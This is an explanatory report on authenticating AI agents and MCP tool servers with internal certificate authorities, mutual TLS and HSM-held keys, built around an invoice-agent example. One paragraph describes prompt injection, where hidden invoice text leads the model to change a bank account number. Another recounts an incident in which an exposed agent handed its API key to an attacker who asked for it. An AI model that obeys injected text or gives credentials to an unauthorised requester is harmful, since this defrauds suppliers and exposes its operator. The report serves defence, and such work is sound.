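# Internal certificate authorities and hardware-backed keys for authenticating AI agents and tool servers

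## What a certificate proves and what agents use today

An internal certificate authority (CA) is a service that an organisation runs to issue certificates to its own machines and programs. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name until a set time. Two programs with certificates from the same authority can verify each other's identity when they connect. Companies have long authenticated servers, laptops and internal services this way, and standards bodies now propose the same for AI agents.

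Two kinds of hardware protect the keys in such a system. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that generates private keys, stores them, and signs with them without releasing them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component of a computer, usually a chip, that holds keys and records what software the computer started.

An agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until its task is done. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for software that runs for one purpose. In the draft, the agent sends the model its context, the model's output selects a tool, the agent calls that tool, and the result may go back to the model as further context. The program around the model, not the model itself,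 opens connections, so the program needs a name and a key. The draft requires that the model never have access to the credentials.

A tool server offers functions, such as sending mail or querying a database, for agents to call. Agents commonly find and call these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server can run as a subprocess on the agent's own machine or as a service on the network. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a local subprocess stays inside the trust boundary of the program that launched it, whereas a networked server needs authentication just as any web application does. The discussion below covers only networked servers.

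### The running example

A company runs 10,000 instances of an agent that processes supplier invoices. Each instance reads invoices through a mail tool server and books them through a ledger tool server. All calls pass through one gateway, an intermediary that authenticates callers and applies rules. The company names its components according to SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying workloads, in which a name has the form of a trust domain followed by a path:

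- `spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice`
- `spiffe://example.internal/gateway`
- `spiffe://example.internal/tool/mail`
- `spiffe://example.internal/tool/ledger`

The trust domain, `example.internal`, is the set of components whose identities come from one authority. In SPIFFE, a single workload can have many running instances that do the same job, so all 10,000 agents can share the first name. Each agent still has its own private key and certificate.

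Suppose one instance sends the gateway a request to book an invoice for €4,200. Laptops, test machines and perhaps an intruder can also send requests over the company network, so the gateway has to verify that this one comes from an invoice agent. The agent is about to send a supplier's bank details, so it has to verify that the machine answering is the gateway. MCP messages don't prove either identity. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a client declares with every request which features it supports, but any program can send the same declaration.

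### Keys, signatures and the chain to a root

Each component generates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can share with anyone because deriving the private key from it is computationally infeasible. The component uses its private key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't identify the holder.

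The certificate ties the agent's public key to a name. In the example, the company's issuing CA signs a statement, in the standard X.509 format, that the key belongs to `spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice` until a set time. SPIFFE calls this kind of credential an SVID, and the certificate form an X.509-SVID. A verifier can rely on the signature only if it has reason to trust the issuing CA, which has its own certificate, signed by a CA above it. These certificates form a chain, in which each is signed by the CA identified in the next, up to the root CA, which signs its own.

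A self-signed root proves nothing by itself, since anyone can create a certificate that reads "example.internal root" and sign it. What makes a root count is that the verifier already has it on a list. That list is the trust store, or trust bundle in SPIFFE's vocabulary. For a chain of certificates C₀ (the agent's) to Cₙ (the root's), and leaving aside checks on individual fields, the gateway accepts if

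- the public key in Cᵢ₊₁ verifies the signature on Cᵢ, for every i from 0 to n − 1;
- the current time falls within the validity period of every certificate;
- Cₙ is in the gateway's trust store.

The gateway can recognise all 10,000 agents with one root certificate on its list, and the company can start another agent without updating the gateway.

A valid chain is still not enough to identify a caller. Certificates are public documents, and an intruder who has copied an agent's certificate can send it as easily as the agent can. The caller must also show that it holds the matching private key, and this happens in mutual TLS (mTLS). TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In its ordinary form only the server presents a certificate. In the mutual form the exchange runs roughly as follows:

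1. The agent and the gateway send each other fresh random values and temporary keys, from which both derive the keys that will encrypt the connection.
2. The gateway sends its certificate and asks for the agent's. With its private key it signs a digest of everything exchanged so far.
3. The agent checks the gateway's chain, the name in the certificate and the signature.
4. The agent sends its own certificate and a signature of the same kind, and the gateway makes the corresponding checks.

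Each signature covers values new to this connection, so an attacker cannot authenticate by replaying a recording of an earlier handshake. The private keys are never sent over the connection.

### What a valid certificate proves

A successful handshake proves only that the peer on this connection holds the private key for an unexpired certificate, issued by a CA the gateway trusts, for the name `spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice`.

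Concluding from this that "this is one of our invoice agents" requires further assumptions. The CA must have checked the right program before it signed, and nobody must have stolen a CA's key or copied the agent's. For the agent's key, SPIFFE assumes that each workload is isolated well enough that a malicious neighbour cannot steal its credentials, and leaves the means of isolation outside the standard. Most of the infrastructure around an internal CA, including the HSM and the TPM, exists to make these assumptions safer.

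A certificate doesn't show whether an agent is behaving well. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain hidden text that causes the language model to change a bank account number, an attack known as prompt injection. The genuine agent then sends the fraudulent instruction from the right machine with an uncopied key, so every check in the handshake succeeds. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, describes this as a form of insider threat, in which an attacker uses the agent's legitimate access while the agent appears to function normally.

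A certificate also doesn't prove that the peer is allowed to do what it asks. A mail server may have a valid certificate, for example, but it should not be booking ledger entries. Kasselman and colleagues therefore place authorisation after authentication, as a decision that each receiving party makes once it knows who is calling. A server configured to accept "any valid certificate" merges the two decisions, because it authorises every caller it authenticates.

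A smaller limit is that mutual TLS does not fully prevent a caller from later denying a request, although the guidance recommends it for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation". The agent signs the handshake, but the requests that follow are protected only by keys that both ends share. The gateway can be confident at the time that the €4,200 booking came from the agent, but it cannot prove this to an auditor from the connection alone, because it could have fabricated the same record itself.

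### Bearer secrets

The common alternative is a bearer secret, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. The server compares the string it receives with the one on record and lets the caller in if they match. API keys are bearer secrets, and so are personal access tokens, which a user creates in a service such as GitHub so that a program can act on the user's account. Ganesan (2026) writes of such secrets that "whoever holds them can use them, from any machine" in *Agent Authenticator*, a proposal for hardware-bound agent credentials.

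A program that authenticates with a certificate uses its private key to create a signature that is valid for only one connection. With an API key, the program sends the key itself in every request, so anyone who can read the request unencrypted, whether on the receiving server, at a proxy or in a debugging log, can reuse the key. Keys also leak from where they are stored. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists configuration files, markdown files and logs among the places where people leave keys unprotected. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that "bearer tokens and static API keys do not prove identity".

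If the invoice company's 10,000 agents shared one API key, the gateway could not tell them apart, and the company would have to replace a leaked key everywhere at once. Giving each agent its own key would let the gateway distinguish them, but the gateway would have to keep 10,000 secrets on record.

Developers nevertheless have a sound reason to use API keys, which work within minutes. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial agent running. A certificate needs an authority to issue it, a way to check the program requesting it, and a renewal process.

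OAuth falls between the two. It is a standard in which a separate authorisation server issues tokens with a limited scope and lifetime. This improves on a permanent key, but Ganesan notes that OAuth tokens are bearer tokens by default. A thief can use one until it expires, unless the deployment adds an extension such as DPoP, which ties the token to a private key held by the client. A count of servers that use OAuth may therefore include servers that would accept a stolen token.

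### What tool servers use at present

The most quoted figures come from the security company Astrix, whose *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported that 88% of open-source MCP servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables, which are plain-text settings that a program receives when it starts.

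The figures come from a crude method. The Astrix team searched GitHub for MCP servers, favouring repositories with many stars, and downloaded the README files of 5,205 of them. A language model then read each README and sorted the credentials it mentioned into categories. The team did not run the servers or examine their code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, and the model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category. The 88% comes from the model's yes-or-no judgement on whether a server needs credentials, which Skverer cautions is probably inaccurate. The ratio between the other two figures looks more reliable. Among servers whose credential type the model could name, about six in seven used a static secret, and the model would have to have misread a great many READMEs for the true ratio to be the reverse. Astrix sells credential management for agents and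 released a product alongside the study.

These numbers mostly describe how tool servers log in to other services, not how agents and tool servers authenticate to each other. For example, when a README tells users to supply a GitHub token, the tool server uses that token to log in to GitHub. An internal CA does not remove the need for such secrets. The company in the example can put certificates on every connection between its agents, gateway and tool servers, but its mail server may still need a password for an outside mail provider that does not trust the CA for `example.internal`.

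Zhou and colleagues have better evidence on connections into the tool server. In a May 2026 study, they took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database intended for internal use, from which anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

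*Exposed by Design* (August 2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, and that some static tokens were predictable or empty. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. Its figure of 8% for OAuth may be lower than the 30% that Zhou and colleagues found because of selection, since servers that don't require authentication are easier to audit.

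None of the three studies has a category for mutual TLS. The two internet scans would have had trouble detecting it, because a server that requires a client certificate rejects connections without one before any MCP message gets through, and neither scan reaches inside company networks, where an internal CA would be used. The number of organisations that already authenticate agents with certificates is unknown. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first MCP specification required no authentication of remote servers, and the March 2025 revision made OAuth the framework for connections over HTTP. An organisation that wants mutual TLS adds it at the transport layer, below OAuth.

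Official advice favours certificates. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that developers give each agent "its own unique keys or certificates". Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and treat hardware protection of the private key as useful but not required for interoperability. NIST's position is less settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, named SPIFFE as one way to identify agents, but asked the public what strong authentication for an agent would consist of and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

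### A stolen key

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described how an attacker stole one of its API keys. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a rented cloud machine behind a web page meant to require a Google login. An AI coding tool had written most of the page, and a flaw in the page silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent on the machine for its API key, added a login key to keep access to the machine, and used the stolen API key for three weeks to run publicly available models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model developer had given METR the credits for free.

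Nobody noticed the theft for so long partly because METR normally uses a very large amount of model output, and partly because the key had no spending limit. The credential also made the theft harder to notice, because the thief's requests carried the same valid string as METR's.

Keeping the private key in a TPM would have changed the first step of the attack, because an agent cannot reveal a key that its software cannot read. But the attacker, with a login on the machine, could probably have continued by having the TPM sign on request until METR shut the machine down. The model developer also would not have accepted a certificate from METR's internal CA in place of an API key. The nearest remedy is to keep the API key on a gateway and have agents authenticate to the gateway with certificates, so that the exposed machine holds no credentials worth stealing.

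### "Trusted by default"

People sometimes describe components with certificates from an internal CA as trusted by default. Here the phrase means only that a component accepts a peer's identity without a separate decision about that peer, because the peer's certificate chain ends in a root in the component's trust store. The single decision to add that root covers every certificate the CA will ever issue under it.

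How many identities that one decision admits depends on what else the authority signs. The standard on SPIFFE trust domains describes an organisation that uses the same root key for several domains, such as staging and production. A verifier that checks only whether the chain ends in the right root will authenticate an identity from any of them. At the invoice company, a half-finished test agent could therefore open an authenticated connection to the production ledger. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that operators restore the separate decision by keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that is not in it. Without such a registry or an equivalent rule, the gateway will accept an invoice agent that started ten seconds ago, and of which it has no record, simply because the agent's certificate chains to the root.

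## The certificate hierarchy and the contents of an agent's certificate

Organisations usually keep the root CA's key offline and use it only to sign the certificates of issuing CAs, which sign the agents' certificates. If the invoice company's root CA signed all 10,000 agent certificates directly, its key would have to be online all the time, because agents start and renew their certificates at any hour. Anyone who stole the key could forge every identity in the company, and the company could recover only by changing the trust store of every component.

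### One root and three issuing CAs

In the running example, each kind of component has its own issuing CA:

```
Example Root CA            offline, signs only CA certificates
├── Agent Issuing CA       signs certificates for agents
├── Tool Issuing CA        signs certificates for tool servers
└── Gateway Issuing CA     signs certificates for the gateway
```

Having separate issuing CAs for agents, tool servers and the gateway lets the company use a different procedure for each. Thousands of agents are created and retired, so their CA has to answer requests automatically. Because there is only one gateway, the company can require an administrator to approve any new machine that requests a certificate in the gateway's name. The three issuing keys can also be kept on different machines, so that someone who breaks into the agent-issuing service does not get the key that signs the gateway's certificate.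 If the agent-issuing key leaks, the company revokes only that CA, and the gateway and tool servers keep their certificates.

Public CAs, which issue certificates to websites, do the same on a larger scale. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 CA certificates with one type of key among those Chrome trusts, all owned by eight companies. Hurst, who founded Google's public CA, explains that a dedicated issuing CA limits the damage if something goes wrong with it, even though the same staff run all of a company's CAs under the same controls.

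Separate issuing CAs limit the damage if one key is stolen, but they don't help if shared staff or controls allow a fault in the process that generates all the keys. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that the CA company eMudhra had generated eight of its subordinate CA keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the private keys. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Chrome blocked the affected keys and removed one eMudhra root. It then took action against the company's remaining root because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the problem was limited to those eight keys.

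### What a stolen issuing key could forge

If an intruder steals the agent-issuing key and signs a certificate for `spiffe://example.internal/gateway`, a tool server that makes only the basic chain checks will accept it, because those checks don't restrict the Agent Issuing CA to agent identities. The company has to add that restriction, either in the CA's certificate or in the rules of the components that verify certificates.

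X.509 offers three fields for this purpose. The simplest is the path length, a number in a CA certificate that limits how many CA certificates can come below it in a chain. The root gets a path length of 1 and each issuing CA gets 0, so an issuing CA can sign agents' certificates but cannot create another CA. This matters most when an intruder can use a key without copying it, for example by taking over the server that sends signing requests to an HSM. The limit means the intruder needs the HSM to sign every forged certificate. Otherwise, they could have the HSM sign a CA certificate for their own key and keep forging certificates after losing access to the server.

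Name constraints list the names that may appear in certificates further down the chain. *X509-SVID*, the standard for SPIFFE certificates, presents them as a way to confine a compromised CA to particular trust domains. They cannot confine it more narrowly, because an X.509 constraint on a URI applies only to the host part, which in a SPIFFE ID is the trust domain. If the company also ran a test domain, `staging.internal`, under the same root, a constraint to `example.internal` would stop the intruder from forging staging identities. The intruder could still forge a gateway's identity, since `/agent` and `/gateway` differ only in the path. A constraint on URIs also does not restrict DNS names, so a component that recognises servers by DNS name needs a second constraint.

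Even this modest protection can be hard to deploy. SPIFFE warns that many libraries do not support URI constraints and reject any certificate chain that contains one. A company that adds a constraint without testing may break its own connections, so the standard leaves constraints optional.

The remaining field, extended key usage, lists the purposes a key may serve, and the two relevant here are server authentication and client authentication. Agents only open connections, tool servers in the example only accept them, and the gateway does both. The company can therefore list only client authentication in the Agent Issuing CA's certificate. An intruder with the agent-issuing key then cannot run a fake gateway that collects suppliers' bank details from agents. But the intruder can still forge a client certificate in the gateway's name and use it to book invoices directly in the ledger, bypassing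 every rule on the real gateway. According to SPIFFE, only some libraries apply a CA's usage list to all certificates below it, so the company has to test the libraries it runs.

The table adds one limit at a time and assumes that every verifier enforces it.

| Limits in force | What the agent-issuing key can forge |
|---|---|
| None | Any component in any trust domain under the root, and new CAs |
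| Path length 0 | Any component in any trust domain under the root |
| Also a name constraint to `example.internal` | Any component in `example.internal` |
| Also client authentication only | Any component in `example.internal`, when it connects as a client |
| Also a rule that ties each name to its issuing CA | Agents only |

The rule in the last row is the only limit in the table that stops the forged gateway from reaching the ledger. Standard X.509 validation does not include this rule, so someone has to configure the ledger server, and every other component that verifies certificates, to accept the name `/gateway` only from a chain that passes through the Gateway Issuing CA.

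The company could instead give each kind of component its own trust domain, such as `agents.example.internal` and `gateways.example.internal`. Under SPIFFE's rules for workloads, a verifier picks the trust bundle for the trust domain in the peer's certificate, and distrusts the peer if the verifier has no such bundle. SPIFFE's designers chose this method because few libraries support URI constraints. Separate trust domains protect the gateway only if they have different roots. If both bundles contain the same root, the forged gateway certificate still chains to that root through the Agent Issuing CA.

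None of these measures stops the thief from forging certificates for invoice agents, because the stolen key is meant to sign agent certificates. The short life of ordinary agent certificates doesn't help either, because the thief chooses the dates on the forged ones. A forged certificate can remain valid until the issuing CA's certificate expires, which is a reason to give issuing CAs much shorter lives than the root.

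### Why a public CA does not fit

A company can't avoid this work by buying its agents' certificates from a public CA, whose root already ships with browsers and operating systems. Public CAs restrict the names a certificate can contain, provide too little privacy and increasingly limit what the certificate can be used for.

A public CA must verify that an applicant controls the domain name in the certificate. ICANN has reserved `.internal` for private networks, so any number of companies can use `example.internal` and none can show that it owns the name. A registered domain would solve that problem, but a SPIFFE ID is a URI, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) allow only DNS names and IP addresses as alternative names. These requirements cover certificates that people's software trusts because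 it comes with the root, so an internal CA can set its own rules.

Public CAs also record the website certificates they issue in Certificate Transparency logs, which anyone can read. Hurst used these logs to calculate that about 23% of unexpired certificates on the web depended on one type of CA key, and to attribute those certificates to individual issuing CAs. If the invoice company used a public CA, a competitor could use the logs to estimate how many agents it runs and to read the names of its tool servers. Hourly certificate renewals for its 10,000 agents would add 240,000 entries to the logs every day.

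The third obstacle is a recent change to public TLS certificates. They used to list both server and client authentication, and some organisations used them for mutual TLS. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), which sets the conditions for a root to be on Chrome's list, phases out certificates that list both uses. Public CAs have set their own dates to match.

| Date | Change |
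|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | New CA certificates under Chrome's roots may list server authentication only |
| 8 July 2026 | Let's Encrypt's last option for client authentication ended |
| 1 March 2027 | DigiCert's period for including client authentication in public TLS certificates ends |
| 15 March 2027 | All newly issued website certificates under Chrome's roots must list server authentication only |

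The last date was also originally 15 June 2026, and many older guides still give it. HARICA (2026) reported that it had not updated its policy document when Google extended the deadline, so it had issued certificates that broke its own policy although Chrome still permitted them. DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* also attributes its later date to Google's extension.

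Other browser makers have not set a matching deadline. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) record that Mozilla's representative had no immediate plan to drop client authentication and that Microsoft's representative still counted it as a supported use. Apple's representative wanted newly included CAs to serve a single purpose. Google's policy is enough on its own to make public CAs comply, because a public CA that Chrome no longer trusted would lose most of its value to websites.

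The policy exempts private enterprise CAs. When Let's Encrypt (2025), a free public CA, announced its own withdrawal from client authentication, it gave the further reason that a private CA serves many of these uses better. For companies that need client certificates other companies will accept, DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) recommends the X9 PKI, a separate hierarchy that DigiCert offers, and reports that the Chrome team also mentioned it as a good alternative. The invoice company doesn't need this because it owns all the components that verify its agents.

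### A sample certificate

The Agent Issuing CA might give one invoice agent the following certificate. The one-hour lifetime is only an illustration.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Serial number | A random number, unique to this certificate |
| Issuer | `CN=Agent Issuing CA, O=Example Company` |
| Validity | 5 December 2026, 09:00 to 10:00 UTC |
| Subject | Empty |
| Subject alternative name (critical) | `URI: spiffe://example.internal/agent/invoice` |
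| Public key | The agent's own key, on the elliptic curve P-384 |
| Basic constraints (critical) | CA: false |
| Key usage (critical) | Digital signature |
| Extended key usage | Server authentication, client authentication |
| Signature | By the Agent Issuing CA, over all the fields above |

The subject field, which holds a person's or server's name in older certificates, can stay empty because the SPIFFE ID in the subject alternative name replaces it. When the subject is empty, SPIFFE requires the alternative name to be marked critical, which means that a verifier must reject the certificate if it does not understand that field. This prevents a verifier from accepting a certificate while ignoring the only name in it.

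The certificate must contain exactly one URI, and verifiers must reject a certificate with more. If one certificate carried both `/agent/invoice` and `/gateway`, the ledger might apply the gateway's permissions while the log recorded an invoice agent. The certificate may contain any number of DNS names, which helps when a tool server must also serve ordinary web clients.

The standard separates certificates that identify a component from those that sign other certificates. An agent's certificate must contain a SPIFFE ID with a path after the trust domain, set the CA flag to false, and not allow its key to sign certificates. A CA's certificate has the opposite settings, and if it has a SPIFFE ID, the ID consists of the trust domain alone. After checking the chain, a verifier must confirm that the peer's certificate is one that identifies a component. Otherwise someone with a CA's key could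 log in with the CA's certificate.

The invoice agent's certificate lists both client and server authentication under extended key usage, even though the agent never accepts connections, because SPIFFE requires both purposes whenever the field is present. This weakens security little, because an agent that tried to pose as the gateway would still present the name `/agent/invoice`, and its peer would reject it. The company can keep the narrower limit in the issuing CA's certificate, as described above. Aembit's *About the X.509-SVID Credential Provider* describes an issuer that departs from the SPIFFE rule by setting only client authentication by default and offering server authentication as an option. A certificate with client authentication alone can still pass the validation steps in the SPIFFE standard, which do not check this field.

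The choice of P-384 reflects news from the first week of December 2026. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting public CA keys on P-256, a smaller and very common curve. The day before that announcement, US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in use. Hurst notes that the statement named no algorithm and thinks Chrome's rule supports the view that the concern is 256-bit curves. The agencies also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

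Chrome's rule does not apply to private CAs, and P-256 signatures are smaller and faster to verify than P-384 signatures. But it makes little sense to create a new root on P-256 now, because a root should last for years and is the hardest key in the hierarchy to replace. The agents' own keys are easier to change. Google also advises website operators to move their servers' keys off P-256, although Chrome does not yet check those keys. P-384 is only an interim choice, because a sufficiently large quantum computer would break both curves.

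### What the name should denote

The company decides what a SPIFFE ID refers to. So far, `/agent/invoice` has stood for a job, whichever copy of the agent does it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the standards community has often blurred the difference between software and a running instance of it. This distinction came up again at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan adds that when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, it is unclear which of the two a service needs to know about.

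A certificate that names the agent's job keeps the gateway's rules short. One line can allow invoice agents to call the ledger, and it stays correct when copies start and stop. If one copy misbehaves, however, the name does not distinguish it from the others. The gateway can log the certificate's serial number, but the number changes at every renewal, so an investigator needs the CA's records to connect the numbers to a machine.

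Alternatively, the company can add an instance identifier to the path, as in `/agent/invoice/7f3a`. The gateway can then block one copy by name, and its rules match on the beginning of the path. Any rules that expect an exact name will need rewriting, and the issuing CA must give each instance a different suffix. This seems worth the extra work for agents that can spend money.

A model version is a poor name for an agent in a certificate, because the program that holds the key often calls a model over the network and may send one request to a large model and the next to a cheaper one. A CA can check which program is requesting a certificate, but it usually cannot check which model that program will call an hour later. The company can record the model in the log entry for each call, where the information is at least current. Using the version of the agent's own code as the name is less of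 a problem, but every release would then require new rules at the gateway.

If the name in the certificate included the user, an agent that works for thirty accountants would need thirty certificates and would have to pick the right one for each connection. Every service it called would also learn whom it was working for. Flanagan worries that such identifiers would let separate services link one person's activities, and points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. The agent can send the user's authorization with each request, separately from the certificate.

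The company should therefore put the agent's job in the certificate's name, and also the instance where the stakes justify it, because its CA can check these details and its rules depend on them.

### Permissions inside the certificate

A name tells the gateway who is calling, and the gateway then has to look up what that caller may do. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes to put part of the answer into the certificate itself. The proposal keeps the SPIFFE ID and adds an extension called AgentIdentity. For the invoice agent, its main entries could be:

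- trust level: 3
- capabilities: `read_data`, `invoice`
- owner organisation: Example Company
- maximum delegation depth: 0

Trust levels run from 0 to 4. An agent at level 0 may only read and monitor. Level 1 adds searching and summarising, and level 2 allows changes to data. Level 3 covers payments and invoices. Level 4 covers irreversible actions such as deleting a production system, each of which needs a person's approval. A verifier must check both that a listed capability covers the requested action and that the trust level is high enough for it.

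The delegation depth limits how many generations of subagents can descend from an agent. An agent with depth 2 can create a child with depth 1, whose own child has depth 0 and cannot delegate. A child's trust level may not exceed its parent's, and its capabilities must be a subset of the parent's. Other optional fields include the address of a "kill switch", which signals the platform running the agent to stop it.

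A tool server can enforce these limits without querying a central service, and an agent cannot alter them without invalidating the CA's signature. Sharif also argues that one company's system cannot interpret another's certificates because every platform now describes its agents in its own format, a problem that a common extension would fix.

Others leave permissions out of the certificate. Kasselman and colleagues, for example, separate authorisation from authentication. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the task force's OAuth working group, does the same. A program uses its SVID to prove its identity to an OAuth authorisation server, and the token that the server issues determines the program's permissions.

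This division is practical because permissions change more often than identities. Suppose the company decides that invoice agents may no longer book invoices. An administrator can make that change by editing one line if the rules are on the gateway. If the permissions are in certificates, the CA has to reissue 10,000 of them, and the old ones remain usable until they expire or every verifier has received notice of the revocation. Certificates that last an hour make this tolerable, but Sharif allows lifetimes of up to 365 days for persistent agents.

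Capabilities are also too coarse for the most important decisions. The capability `invoice` does not distinguish a €4,200 booking from a €420,000 one, or a known supplier from a new one, so the gateway needs its own rules for those cases. An empty capability list leaves the agent restricted only by its trust level, rather than denying it all capabilities. The draft advises against using an empty list in production.

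A deeper objection is that Sharif's rules only require the CA to check that the capabilities are spelled correctly. The platform that requests the certificate and the party that relies on it decide whether the agent should have them. A tool server that trusts the list is therefore trusting the platform, and according to the draft, an attacker who took over a platform could obtain certificates with raised trust levels.

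The extension is also non-critical, so older software accepts the certificate and ignores the limits. This makes the proposal easy to adopt one component at a time, but an agent restricted to reading could still write to any tool server that hasn't been upgraded and has no access rules of its own.

A verifier cannot check delegation limits from the certificates alone, because a subagent's certificate does not identify its parent agent. Agents cannot sign certificates, so the certificate names the CA as issuer, and the AgentIdentity structure has no field for a reference to the parent. The draft's alternative is a ledger that the platform keeps, which brings back the central lookup that the extension was meant to avoid.

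The extension would be most useful between companies that have no shared policy service, but the draft tells verifiers not to rely on trust levels or capabilities from a foreign trust domain unless explicitly configured to do so. It also recommends publishing agent certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, while warning that this may reveal how many agents an organisation has and what they can do.

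The extension adds little for the invoice company, which already runs a gateway with rules. A few permanent limits, such as a ban on delegation, might be worth putting in the certificate as a backstop. Sharif similarly defines the trust level as a maximum that the platform may lower at runtime.

The draft has no official standing. Version 03, dated 31 July 2026, is an individual submission from Sharif's company, CyberSecAI. No working group had adopted it, and it expires on 26 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It contains errors that would prevent independent implementations from working together. One passage gives the AgentIdentity extension the numeric identifier 1 under the company's number, while another gives it 2.1 and assigns 1 to certificate policies. The sample certificate lists only a new "agent identity" purpose under extended key usage, which breaks the SPIFFE rule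 on which the profile builds. According to the draft, this also prevents the certificate from serving as a TLS client certificate, so an invoice agent with a certificate copied from the sample could not authenticate to a gateway that checks the field.

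## Keeping the root key in a hardware security module

The limits in an issuing CA's certificate protect the invoice company only while nobody else can use the root key. Anyone who can use it can sign a certificate for a new issuing CA without those limits, and every component will accept that certificate. The company therefore generates the root key inside an HSM, requires several people to approve each use, and keeps the device switched off the rest of the time.

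### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted session in which an organisation generates a root key in front of witnesses. The organisation needs a record of the session because an auditor cannot tell from the root certificate whether someone copied the private key when it was generated. The CA/Browser Forum requires public CAs to follow a written script when generating a root key and to have an auditor witness the session or watch a recording. An internal CA can do less, but a script, two witnesses and a camera require little money or effort.

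At the invoice company the ceremony could run like this:

1. The witnesses check the HSM's serial number, firmware version and seals. They start a laptop that has no network connection from a disk whose digest is in the script.
2. An administrator initialises the HSM and creates five smart cards, one for each key holder.
3. Three holders insert their cards, and the HSM generates the root key pair.
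4. The HSM signs the root certificate. A witness reads out the certificate's fingerprint, a short digest of its contents, and everyone writes it down.
5. The administrator loads the requests from the three issuing CAs. The witnesses compare the public key in each request with a fingerprint that the CA's operator sent separately, and the holders approve the three signatures.
6. The administrator copies the root key in encrypted form to a second HSM and tests the copy.
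7. The witnesses sign the log and seal the devices and cards in numbered bags.

Only the comparison in step 5 stops an intruder from substituting their own request, since the HSM will sign either one. Witnesses watching the screen cannot tell whether a key was generated with too little randomness, as eMudhra's was. The company depends on the HSM's random number generator, and on whoever tested it, for sufficient randomness.

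The rule that three of the five holders must approve is a quorum. Some HSMs enforce it by counting approvals. Others split the secret that unlocks the device, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a secret *s* and a large prime *p*, the HSM picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and forms

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

Card 1 stores f(1), card 2 stores f(2), and so on. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three cards let the HSM compute f(0), which is *s*. Two cards reveal nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s*, exactly one quadratic passes through (0, *s*) and the two known points.

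If using the root key requires three of five cards, the company can lose two cards and still use the key, and two dishonest cardholders cannot use it on their own. Requiring all five would protect better against collusion, but losing one card would make the key unusable. Neither threshold helps if all five cards are kept in one safe that a single administrator can open.

### Storage, backup and retirement

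The root can stay offline because verifying a chain takes only the root's certificate, which every component already has. The root uses its private key only to sign, which it rarely needs to do. If the issuing CAs have five-year certificates and the root signs a new list of revoked CAs every six months, the holders meet about twice a year.

The backup goes to a second HSM, usually of the same make. The two devices establish a shared encryption key, the quorum approves the transfer, and the first device sends the root key to the second in encrypted form. Vendors' transfer methods are rarely compatible, so the company will probably have to stay with the same HSM vendor for the life of the key. The second device belongs in another building, with enough cards nearby to make a quorum. If every copy of the key were lost, existing certificates would keep working until they expired, but the company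 could not create a new issuing CA without adding a new root to every trust store.

To retire the root, the company first removes the root certificate from its components. The holders then erase the key from both HSMs and destroy the cards, again before witnesses. A forgotten backup is as dangerous as the original key while any component still trusts the root.

### What the HSM returns to its caller

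Most CA software reaches an HSM through PKCS#11, a programming interface that the standards body OASIS maintains. To sign a certificate, the software

1. opens a session with the HSM and logs in with a PIN;
2. searches for the key by its label and receives a handle, a number that refers to the key and is useless outside the HSM;
3. passes the handle and the name of a signing method;
4. sends the data and receives a signature, which for a P-384 key is 96 bytes long.

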